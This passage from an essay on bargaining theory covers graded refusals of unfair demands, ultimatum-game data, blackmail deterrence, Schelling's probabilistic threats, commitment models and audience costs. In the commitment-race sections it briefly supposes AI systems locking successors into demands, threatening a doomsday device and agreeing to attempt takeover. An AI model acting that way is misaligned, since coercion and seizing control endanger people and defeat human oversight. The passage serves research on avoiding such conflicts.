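The first penalty leaves them with 49% each. Both are now two points short of 51%, so each destroys another point of the other's share, which leaves 48%. Now they are three points short, so the extra penalty grows to 1.5 points and leaves 47.5%. The next steps leave 47.25% and 47.125%. To find where this ends, let x be the share that no longer changes:

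x = 49 − ½(51 − x), so x = 47.

Each side ends up with 47%, and 6% of the pie is gone. They can skip the steps and go straight there.

The post works out only this case, but the same algebra covers unequal claims. If one side claims a% and the other claims b%, and the claims overlap, their final shares x and y satisfy

x = (100 − b) − ½(b − y)

y = (100 − a) − ½(a − x),

which gives x = 200 − a − 2b. Each extra point that a side claims therefore costs it one point and costs the other side two. The table shows what happens to someone who faces a claim of 51%, with that person's final share first.

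| Claim against 51% | Trimming the excess only | With the extra penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49, 51 | 49, 51 |
| 51% | 49, 49 | 47, 47 |
| 60% | 49, 40 | 38, 29 |
| 70% | 49, 30 | 28, 9 |

If each side only trims the other's excess, someone who claims 70% ends up with 49%, the same as if they had claimed 49%. They therefore lose nothing by claiming 70%, and they gain if the other side asks for only 30%. Armstrong's solution has the same weakness, since each side gets whatever the other leaves for it.

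With the extra penalty, claiming 70% loses 21 points against someone who claims 51%. It gains only about 11 against the pushover, because the post also has modest claimants share whatever nobody has claimed, and someone who asked for 49% would get almost half of the remaining 21 points. Claiming 70% would therefore be worthwhile only if about two-thirds of the people the claimant met were pushovers.

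The rate of half a point matters. At a tenth of a point, two claims of 51% would leave each side with 48.8%, but a claimant would lose only 0.11 points for each extra point claimed. At nine-tenths, a claimant would lose 9 points for each extra point, and the same two claims would leave each side with 31%. At a full point, the destruction would continue until nothing was left.

The author initially gave this approach a 75% chance of solving the problem of commitment races, but later found a flaw in the argument. The flaw was the exception discussed earlier, for agents who became immovable before they knew it would help them. The author then claimed only that if two sides do race and their commitments overlap slightly, graded destruction keeps the overlap from turning into a disaster.

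### How people respond to low offers

People playing the ultimatum game refuse low offers much more often than the graded rule requires. *Ultimatum Game* reports the acceptance rates in this table, which come from one study. The proposer's average is calculated from those rates.

| Offer to the responder | Responders who accept | Proposer's average | Limit under the graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
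| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83.3% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71.4% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62.5% |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55.6% |

On average, a proposer loses almost nothing by offering $4 instead of $5, but loses a lot by offering less than $4. Proposers who offer $3 or $2 earn, on average, about the amount they offered, as if responders were trying to give proposers about as much as proposers tried to give them. Responders who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers accepted $4 offers more often, about 92% of the time, so a proposer who faced only such people would average $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5.

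*Ultimatum Game* suggests a reason for the harsher refusals. Some responders are "doves", who accept almost anything, and a proposer may not be able to tell who they are. Suppose doves accept a $3 offer 90% of the time, which gives the proposer $6.30 on average, while other responders accept it 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 pays better than offering $5.

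The other responders can restore the incentive by refusing more often. If a tenth of responders are doves, the rest have to accept $3 offers less than about 69% of the time, and if a quarter are doves, less than about 65%. They would need to go as low as 45% only if well over half of responders were doves, so the presence of doves can explain some extra severity, but probably not this much.

Responders also consider what the proposer could have done. When the experimenters don't allow offers above $2, people are far more likely to accept $2. This makes sense if people refuse low offers to influence proposers, because refusing can't produce a better offer when the proposer can't make one.

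### When the payoffs are unknown

To calculate the limit, Alice needs to know what Bob gets from a fair deal, from the deal he demands and from a refusal, but she often won't. Suppose she is selling the car that is worth $5,000 to her, and Bob offers $6,000. If it is worth $7,000 to him, the offer splits the gain evenly and she should accept. If it is worth $8,000 to him, he would gain $2,000 instead of a fair $1,500, so she should accept less than 75% of the time. If it is worth $9,000 to him, the limit falls to two-thirds.

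If Alice doesn't know what the car is worth to Bob, she can choose a probability low enough for any value she considers possible. Half is always low enough here, because his fair share is half the gain and he can't get more than all of it. But if Bob values the car at $7,000 and offers a fair price, he would then lose half his deals. Bob also has a reason to claim that he values the car at $7,000, whatever it is actually worth to him. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can avoid waste entirely without giving someone a reason to lie about their preferences.

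In Chicken, a mistake about Bob's losses can do much more harm. If Bob would lose only 10 in a crash, Alice has to give in less than 80% of the time to deter him. If she wrongly thinks he would lose 100 and gives in 97% of the time, he averages 4.55, so he gains by committing. But if she gives in 80% of the time, her own average is −20.8. If she knows nothing about how much Bob would lose from a refusal, no positive probability of giving in is certain to deter him, and the cautious answer is to always refuse.

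How often Alice should refuse also depends on Bob's alternatives. Yudkowsky points out that a penalty does no good if the other side can get the same offer again from someone else. If Bob loses nothing by asking new people until someone says yes, random refusals don't deter him at all. If he would make $3 elsewhere after a refusal, Alice has to accept his demand for $6 less than two-thirds of the time to deter him, instead of less than five-sixths.

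Alice can find the limit without comparing her satisfaction with Bob's. If he measured all his payoffs in units half the size, F, D and N would double and the ratio would stay the same. Choosing a fair outcome usually requires some comparison, and the 2013 proposal assumes that each side already has a way to choose one.

### When the sides disagree about what is fair

Bob may ask for more because he thinks he deserves it. In Yudkowsky's novel, the children earn their 12 sweets by solving a puzzle together, and sometimes one of them has to work harder. Suppose one child needs 3 sweets to make up for the effort and the other needs 1. Subtracting those 4 sweets leaves a gain of 8. If they divide the gain equally, the child who worked harder gets 7 sweets in total and the other gets 5.

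If the other child thinks only 6:6 is fair, they see a 7:5 proposal as greedy and refuse it slightly more than one time in seven. The hard worker's average gain, after subtracting effort, then falls from 4 to 3, and the other child's falls from 4 to about 3.3. Refusing every 7:5 proposal would be much worse for both, since they would have done the work for nothing.

In the novel, fewer proposals fail as the children converge on a shared idea of fairness. But under the rule, if Alice changes her idea of fairness because Bob keeps insisting on $6, he can profit by insisting. If she never changes it, they may go on wasting money indefinitely. She can reasonably change her mind when she learns something relevant, such as how hard Bob worked, but not merely because he repeats his demand. She may find it hard to separate the two, since Bob has an incentive to exaggerate how hard he worked.

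People differ about this. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half the Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30%. The farmers and the other group differed both in what they considered fair and in how much they would give up to punish unfairness. *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity* summarises the wider research, in which people typically accept even splits and mostly refuse offers below about 30%.

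The waste grows with the disagreement. If Alice thinks an even split is fair, they lose about a sixth of the money on average when Bob insists on $6, and three-eighths when he insists on $8. In a negotiation over many issues, the two sides might start so far apart that the rule would be almost as wasteful as refusing every unfair offer.

### When the demander doesn't respond

Some people will ask for $6 whatever Alice does, and refusing them only costs her money. Suppose a share s of proposers respond to her policy and the rest always ask for $6. If she accepts everything, the responsive ones leave her $1 and the others leave her $4. Under the graded rule, she gets $5 from the responsive ones and $3.33 on average from the others. The graded rule is better when

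5s + 3.33(1 − s) > s + 4(1 − s),

which means s is above one-seventh. Refusing every unfair offer beats accepting everything only if s is above one-half, and it never beats the graded rule.

The case for resisting is weaker in Chicken than in the trust game. Giving in 97% of the time is better than always swerving only if about half of the drivers who might throw out their steering wheels would respond to the policy, and never giving in is better only if more than 97% of them would. In the trust game, Alice did better by penalising immovable robots as long as more than 4% of their makers responded to her rule.

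Alice should make an exception for things nobody designed to influence her. *Ultimatum Game* gives the example of a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, which a farmer should harvest anyway. Similarly, Alice should swerve to avoid a falling boulder. But she shouldn't give in every time to a robot that someone programmed to refuse less than $9, because its maker may have expected her to give in.

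If it makes sense for Alice to fix a rule that ignores Bob's pressure, it also makes sense for Bob to fix a demand that ignores her refusals. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. To avoid a clash, each could promise to back down if the demands turned out to be incompatible. But each might fear that the other would see this promise and ask for more, so neither makes it. The graded rule limits the damage from such a clash, but it doesn't determine whose idea of fairness should prevail.

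### Reducing the cost of refusals

Refusals are wasteful, but they should be rare. If proposers know the graded rule and agree with Alice about what is fair, they make fair offers and she never refuses anyone. When they disagree with her, the rule wastes less than refusing every unfair offer would. Some waste is unavoidable, because the refusals that cause it also make demanding more than a fair share unprofitable.

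DiGiovanni proposes making failed negotiations less harmful through a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how two sides bargain that leaves both better off, whatever strategies they started with. The two sides don't have to agree about what is fair. For example, suppose one AI system demands half the influence over the values of a successor, and another demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep their demands but agree that, if they can't reach a deal, both will try to take over without using the device.

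Under certain assumptions about what the two sides believe and can verify, they can ensure that neither ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. If both demand 60%, each would then get at least 40%, compared with 20% under the pie rule with its extra penalty.

Both sides may demand more if failure harms them less. DiGiovanni therefore considers conditions such as making the same demand whether or not the other side accepts the softer fallback. Suppose Bob would ask for 50% if a clash destroyed everything, but asks for 60% once he knows he will keep at least 40%. Alice would then be better off without the fallback.

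## Threats and refusals that may not hold

In the trust game, Alice loses money when Bob breaks his commitment. A blackmailer is also a predictor, but profits only if the target breaks a commitment to refuse. The blackmailer doesn't need a rule or a deposit to respond to small deviations, because exploiting them is already a best response.

### How large a leak invites blackmail

Suppose a target has committed to refusing blackmail but gives in with probability q. A blackmailer who knows q gains G if the target pays. If the target refuses, the blackmailer carries out the threat and loses C, perhaps by risking arrest. Making the threat is profitable on average when qG is more than (1 − q)C, or

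q > C / (G + C).

The table applies this to a demand for $100. It also shows the target's average loss at three values of q if the threatened harm is $500.

| Cost of carrying out the threat | Threshold for q | Loss at q = 0.5% | Loss at q = 2% | Loss at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 9.1% | $0 | $0 | $460 |
| $1 | 1.0% | $0 | $492 | $460 |
| $0 | 0 | $498 | $492 | $460 |

Below the threshold, the leak does no harm, because a blackmailer who understands the odds leaves the target alone. Just above it, the commitment leaves the target worse off than having none. A target who gives in 2% of the time to a blackmailer with costs of $1 loses $492 on average, while one who always pays loses only $100. Refusing 98% of the time isn't enough to deter the threat, so the blackmailer usually ends up carrying it out. Always paying isn't a good policy either, since the blackmailer could then ask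 for almost $500.

If the target can't get q below 2%, it can try to change the blackmailer's payoffs. It could limit its access to money so that it can't pay $49 or more, or report every threat to the police so that a refused threat costs the blackmailer more than $2.04. It also has to give in less often to larger demands, much as a responder has to accept greedier offers less often. When carrying out the threat costs $10, a 2% chance of giving in is low enough to deter a demand for $100 but not one for $1,000, where the threshold is 1%.

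A target usually doesn't know who might threaten it. Suppose potential blackmailers have costs spread evenly between $0 and $20. If q is 1%, about 5% of them find a threat worthwhile, and the target loses an average of $25 per potential blackmailer. If q is 0.1%, the average loss is about $2.50. Any q above zero makes a threat worthwhile for some blackmailers, because some have almost no costs, but each reduction in q lowers the target's average loss.

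A blackmailer who can predict the target's action makes a threat only when the target will pay. A target with any chance of paying may therefore face threats, but the blackmailer never has to carry one out, so a 2% chance of paying costs the target only $2 on average. The target would lose less to a blackmailer who sees only probabilities and has costs of $10, but far more if those costs were $1.

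These calculations assume that the blackmailer carries out every refused threat, but the blackmailer has the same credibility problem as a strict Alice.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat can work even if the person making it probably won't carry it out. Suppose Bob can earn $5 by doing something Alice wants to prevent, and Alice threatens to make him lose $100 if he does it. If he would keep the $5 even if punished, defying her loses him money on average when the chance of punishment is above 5%. If the punishment would also take away the $5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%.

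Thomas Schelling worked out this kind of threat in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling (1980) scales the payoffs so that defiance gains 1 and the punishment costs X. A threat then deters if its probability is above

1 / (1 + X).

If punishing Bob also costs Alice $100, then carrying out a threat to punish him with certainty means giving up $100 for nothing. Carrying out a threat to expose him to a 5% risk of punishment costs her $5 on average, so she needs much less incentive to follow through. But if she draws a random number and then has to punish Bob herself, she may be tempted to draw again, as she was under the graded rule. She can avoid this by starting something dangerous that she can't fully control. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

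His example reverses the roles in Parfit's story. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the driver until the car speeds up. Once it does, they share a real risk of crashing until the hitchhiker gives in. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it.

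Alice could make the punishment smaller instead of less likely. In Schelling's model, a 50% chance of a fine has the same effect as a certain fine of half the size. Making the punishment uncertain is useful when the only one available is too large and can't be divided, such as a grenade when tear gas would have been enough.

A threat that works costs nothing to carry out, so an oversized one may seem harmless. It becomes expensive if it fails. Bob may not hear the threat, may be unable to comply, or may not mind the punishment. Suppose one person in ten defies Alice for reasons like these, and compliance is worth $5 to her. If she always punishes defiance, her average payoff is

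0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $100 = −$5.50.

She would do better to threaten no one than to threaten certain punishment. If she instead punishes defiance only 5% of the time, she still deters the other nine people, and her average payoff is $4. Any probability between 4.8% and 45% deters them and leaves her with a profit. Threatening certain punishment is worthwhile only if fewer than 4.8% of people would defy her regardless. If more than about 51% would, she can't profit from any threat strong enough to deter the rest.

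These figures assume that a stronger threat wouldn't deter any of the people who defy Alice. Schelling compares this to a population of burglars in which some steal for money and others steal for fun. If people's motives vary more gradually, each increase in the risk deters a few more of them, and Alice may want to set the risk well above the minimum.

An agent may also carry out a threat by accident. A guard dog that is quick to bite intruders may also bite innocent visitors. Suppose Alice is half as likely to punish Bob when he complies as when he doesn't. A threat of certain punishment then costs her $47.50 on average even if he complies, while a 5% threat leaves her with about $2.40.

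Blackmailers can use the same method by threatening a chance of harm instead of certain harm. A target who faces $500 of harm and judges each case separately would rather pay $100 if the chance of harm is above 20%. If the blackmailer sets the chance at 21%, a refused threat costs the blackmailer an average of $2.10 instead of $10. Threatening is then profitable if the target has more than a 2.1% chance of paying, down from 9.1%. So even a target who is willing to call bluffs needs to keep its chance of paying small.

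### Treating a small risk as zero

Bob might ignore any risk of punishment below 10%. If Alice sets a 6% risk and he keeps the $5 each time, he loses an average of $1 per attempt. After 50 attempts, he has earned $250, has probably been caught at least once, and has lost an average of $300 to punishments. Alice also loses an average of $6 each time he defies her.

If she knows Bob ignores small risks, she has to either threaten him with a risk above 10% or make no threat. Ignoring small risks helps him if it makes her give up, and hurts him if she doesn't know or carries on anyway. Small risks can also add up. He would accept each of ten separate 8% risks, although together they give him a 57% chance of being punished at least once.

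A blackmailer makes a similar mistake by rounding a target's 1% chance of giving in down to zero, but this mistake benefits the target. The target receives no threats, even from a blackmailer who would lose nothing by making them.

### Bargaining commitments that can fail

Schelling also described bargaining as a contest in which each side tries to convince the other that it can't retreat. Vincent Crawford formalized this in 1982. Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012) describes his model, in which two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each side learns its own penalty for backing down, which is the same however much it concedes, and chooses whether to back down. If both penalties are too high, there is no deal.

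When the other side's commitment is likely to hold, asking for more than its demand leaves is risky, and compatible demands can be stable. There is more to gain from overreaching if that commitment will probably fail. Weak commitments can therefore produce occasional impasses, because each side hopes that only its own commitment will hold.

In Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model, attempting to commit has a small cost, and each attempt works with probability q. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100 and would split it evenly if neither were committed. If Bob asks for $50, Alice would get $50 even if she stayed flexible, so committing to $50 isn't worth the cost. But if she stays flexible, Bob does better by claiming all $100.

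If commitments never fail, Bob can take the whole $100 by claiming everything first, because Alice would get nothing by making her own claim and so saves the cost of making one. If his commitment might fail, she has a reason to try, because she could win everything when hers holds and his doesn't. When the cost is small enough, both sides claim everything and reach an impasse with probability q². The table ignores the cost of attempting to commit.

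| Chance that each commitment holds | Chance of impasse | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | $49.50 |
| 50% | 25% | $37.50 |
| 90% | 81% | $9.50 |
| 99% | 98% | $1.00 |

A 1% chance that a commitment fails can leave the two sides much worse off in total than perfectly reliable commitments, which could let one side take everything without a fight. Perfect reliability doesn't guarantee peace, though, because the model also has an outcome in which both sides randomise and conflict is likely.

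The outcome is gentler when people can only insist on a price they have named or compromise. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and try to commit to it, and each attempt has a small chance of working. Someone whose attempt works has to insist; otherwise they can insist or compromise. Neither knows whether the other's attempt has worked. If both compromise, they settle between the two prices, and if both insist, there is no sale.

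Suppose the object is worth nothing to the seller and $100 to the buyer, neither minds risk, they haggle equally well, and each commitment works 1% of the time. Under Tatur's conditions, the seller then asks for about $50.50, the buyer offers about $49.50, and they nearly always settle on $50. By compromising, the buyer gives up about 50 cents but avoids a 1% chance of losing a purchase that would leave them about $50 better off. If the seller asked for more, the buyer would rather insist than compromise.

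Now suppose the seller's commitments work 3% of the time and the buyer's still work 1% of the time. The price rises to about $75 because the buyer has more reason to fear an impasse. Both commitments work, and the sale falls through, only about three times in 10,000, but the risk of this determines how the two sides divide the money in all the other cases. A buyer who rounded the seller's 3% down to zero would see no danger in insisting, and would lose the sale whenever the seller was committed.

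Tatur uses the model to explain why negotiators announce positions that few people expect them to keep. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance that his government would back down on pensions and labour rules. In July he signed a preliminary deal that crossed most of his "red lines" in return for €86 billion. Tatur also cites wage talks in Germany that year, where the union IG Metall asked for 5.5%, employers offered 2.2%, and the two sides settled on 3.4%. The examples fit the model, but they don't show that the small chance of commitment caused the final terms.

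Commitments can also wear off. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let them end at random times, after which negotiators can make new ones. Each side starts by committing to a demand that the other won't accept, and they agree once one side's commitment ends. In this model, the two sides agree sooner and on more equal terms if commitments wear off faster.

### Backing down at a known cost

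The risk of impasse largely disappears when both sides know the penalty for backing down. In Muthoo (1996), *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, two bargainers each commit to a share at the same time and can later revoke the commitment if they accept a penalty. The model has one equilibrium, without impasse, in which the shares follow the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains, adjusted for these penalties. A bargainer gets a larger share if each additional concession would carry a larger penalty for them.

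Dutta replaces the formula with a second round, in which each side chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other has left. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, and each loses $1 for every dollar they back down from their demand. If Bob asks for $80, Alice can ask for $41, which puts their demands $21 over the total. Accepting his offer would give her $20 minus $21, so she would rather have no deal. Accepting hers would give Bob $59 minus $21, so he backs down.

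Bob's large demand therefore gives Alice a commitment she wouldn't otherwise have, because it leaves her so little that retreating is worse for her than getting nothing. He can avoid this by asking for no more than two-thirds of the money.

More generally, let a and b be what Alice and Bob lose for each dollar they concede. In equilibrium, Alice's share of the money is at most

(1 + a) / (1 + a + b),

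and Bob's is at most (1 + b) / (1 + a + b). The table shows the shares that Alice can receive.

| Alice's loss per dollar conceded | Bob's loss per dollar conceded | Alice's share of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $33.30 to $66.70 |
| $2 | $1 | $50.00 to $75.00 |
| $10 | $10 | $47.60 to $52.40 |
| $20 | $10 | $64.50 to $67.70 |

Higher costs narrow the range. When they are very high, the ratio of the two shares is close to the ratio of the costs. Dutta considers only equilibria in which neither side randomises its demand, and in these the two sides always agree.

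The result changes a little if the bargainers can try again. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) lets them make new demands whenever neither backs down. They agree immediately if they would abandon any plan on seeing one that was better for both. Otherwise, they may begin with extreme demands and soften them over time. Delay leaves both worse off, but there is a limit to how long it can last.

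So whether a revocable commitment causes an impasse depends heavily on what the two sides know. If Alice and Bob both know that Bob would lose $38 by refusing Alice's offer, they can predict that he will accept it. In Crawford's model, the two sides choose their demands before either knows the cost of backing down, and sometimes both then find that backing down would be worse than an impasse.

### Audience costs

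Political leaders can make it harder for themselves to back down by announcing their demands in public. If they accept less, voters may see them as weak or incompetent. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. James Fearon argued in 1994 that audience costs help leaders show how determined they are, because a leader who is bluffing would hesitate to risk the penalty. He also thought that voters can punish leaders more easily in democracies, which might help explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

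In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009) show that a public commitment backed by audience costs can win concessions even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose two countries are dividing territory worth 100, and each would get 40 on average from a war after counting its costs. Both would accept any division that gives each at least 40. If one leader's public promises raise the least that leader can accept from 40 to 55, the other has to offer 55 to avoid a war.

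If both leaders do this, they need 110 between them, so they fight and get 40 each. Before they made their promises, both would have preferred an even split. Tarar and Leventoǧlu find that war can result when both sides use public commitments in this way.

The two sides can also do damage without going to war. Leventoğlu and Tarar studied this in an earlier model from 2005. When two negotiating leaders face similar penalties at home for breaking a public promise, each gains by making a high demand whatever the other does. They can't both get what they demanded, so both suffer the penalty. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and each cell lists the first leader's payoff first.

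| | Second leader stays quiet | Second leader demands 60 in public |
|---|---|---|
| First leader stays quiet | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| First leader demands 60 in public | 60, 40 | 45, 45 |

In the bottom right cell, they settle on 50 each, and each loses 5 for falling short. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which gives both leaders a reason to negotiate in secret. Dutta notes that the loss disappears only in the limit where neither side minds delay.

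If the other side doesn't know how resolved a leader is, a public commitment can be hard to use as a signal because it can also win a better offer. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2008) examines a challenger who may or may not be determined to fight. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100. A determined challenger needs 50 to avoid war, a reluctant one needs 30, and the defender would get 30 from a war with either. If a determined challenger could prove its resolve by publicly committing to 60, a reluctant one would make the same commitment to get the same offer. To prevent this, the determined challenger has to demand more than 70, the most that the defender will give up. The defender then learns that the challenger is determined but still rejects the demand, and they fight.

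A moderate commitment can still prevent a war. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the challenger is determined and a 60% chance that it is reluctant. The defender can offer 50, which both kinds accept, or 30, which only the reluctant kind accepts. The smaller offer leaves the defender with 54 on average, so it offers 30 and risks war. Now suppose both kinds publicly commit, which raises the reluctant one's minimum to 40. The smaller offer must then be 40, which leaves the defender with only 48 on average, so it offers 50 instead. The commitment makes a low offer less attractive to the defender, even though the defender learns nothing about which kind of challenger it faces.

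All of this depends on voters punishing leaders who back down. Tarar and Leventoğlu cite survey evidence that they do, but the penalty may be avoidable. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the assumption that compromise always damages a leader's reputation, and tests how leaders can negotiate a compromise without losing public support. A leader who can explain a retreat well can settle more easily, but has less leverage if the other side expects voters to accept the explanation.

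### Commitments in the laboratory

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues that tested revocable commitments in a game based on the ultimatum game. Responders chose the smallest offer they would accept and a cost they would pay for accepting less. The proposer saw both numbers before making an offer. For example, a responder who insists on $6 but would lose only $2 by backing down still gains $1 by accepting $3, so the proposer has little reason to believe the responder will hold out for $6.

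Proposers gave more to responders whose cost of backing down was high enough to make it unprofitable, but many responders chose a cost that was too low. In some sessions, responders could also see whether the proposer had made a commitment. This didn't change their behavior, even though two incompatible commitments could leave both sides with nothing.

Chlaß and Miettinen ran an experiment in which pairs of people divided €12 and could make irrevocable commitments. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. A responder who could commit first should have demanded €10, because the proposer would get €2 whether they accepted or refused. But responders asked for about half or slightly more. When both sides could commit at the same time, their demands were even closer to an equal split, although proposers had nothing to gain by committing.

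In the later rounds, nearly all the pairs who could make commitments reached a deal, while pairs in the ordinary ultimatum game kept losing money to refusals. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. Commitments in their experiment always held, so it doesn't test what happens when commitments fail. But it casts doubt on one step in the 2008 model, where both sides try to claim everything. If people ask for only half, their demands are compatible, and a failed commitment does no damage.
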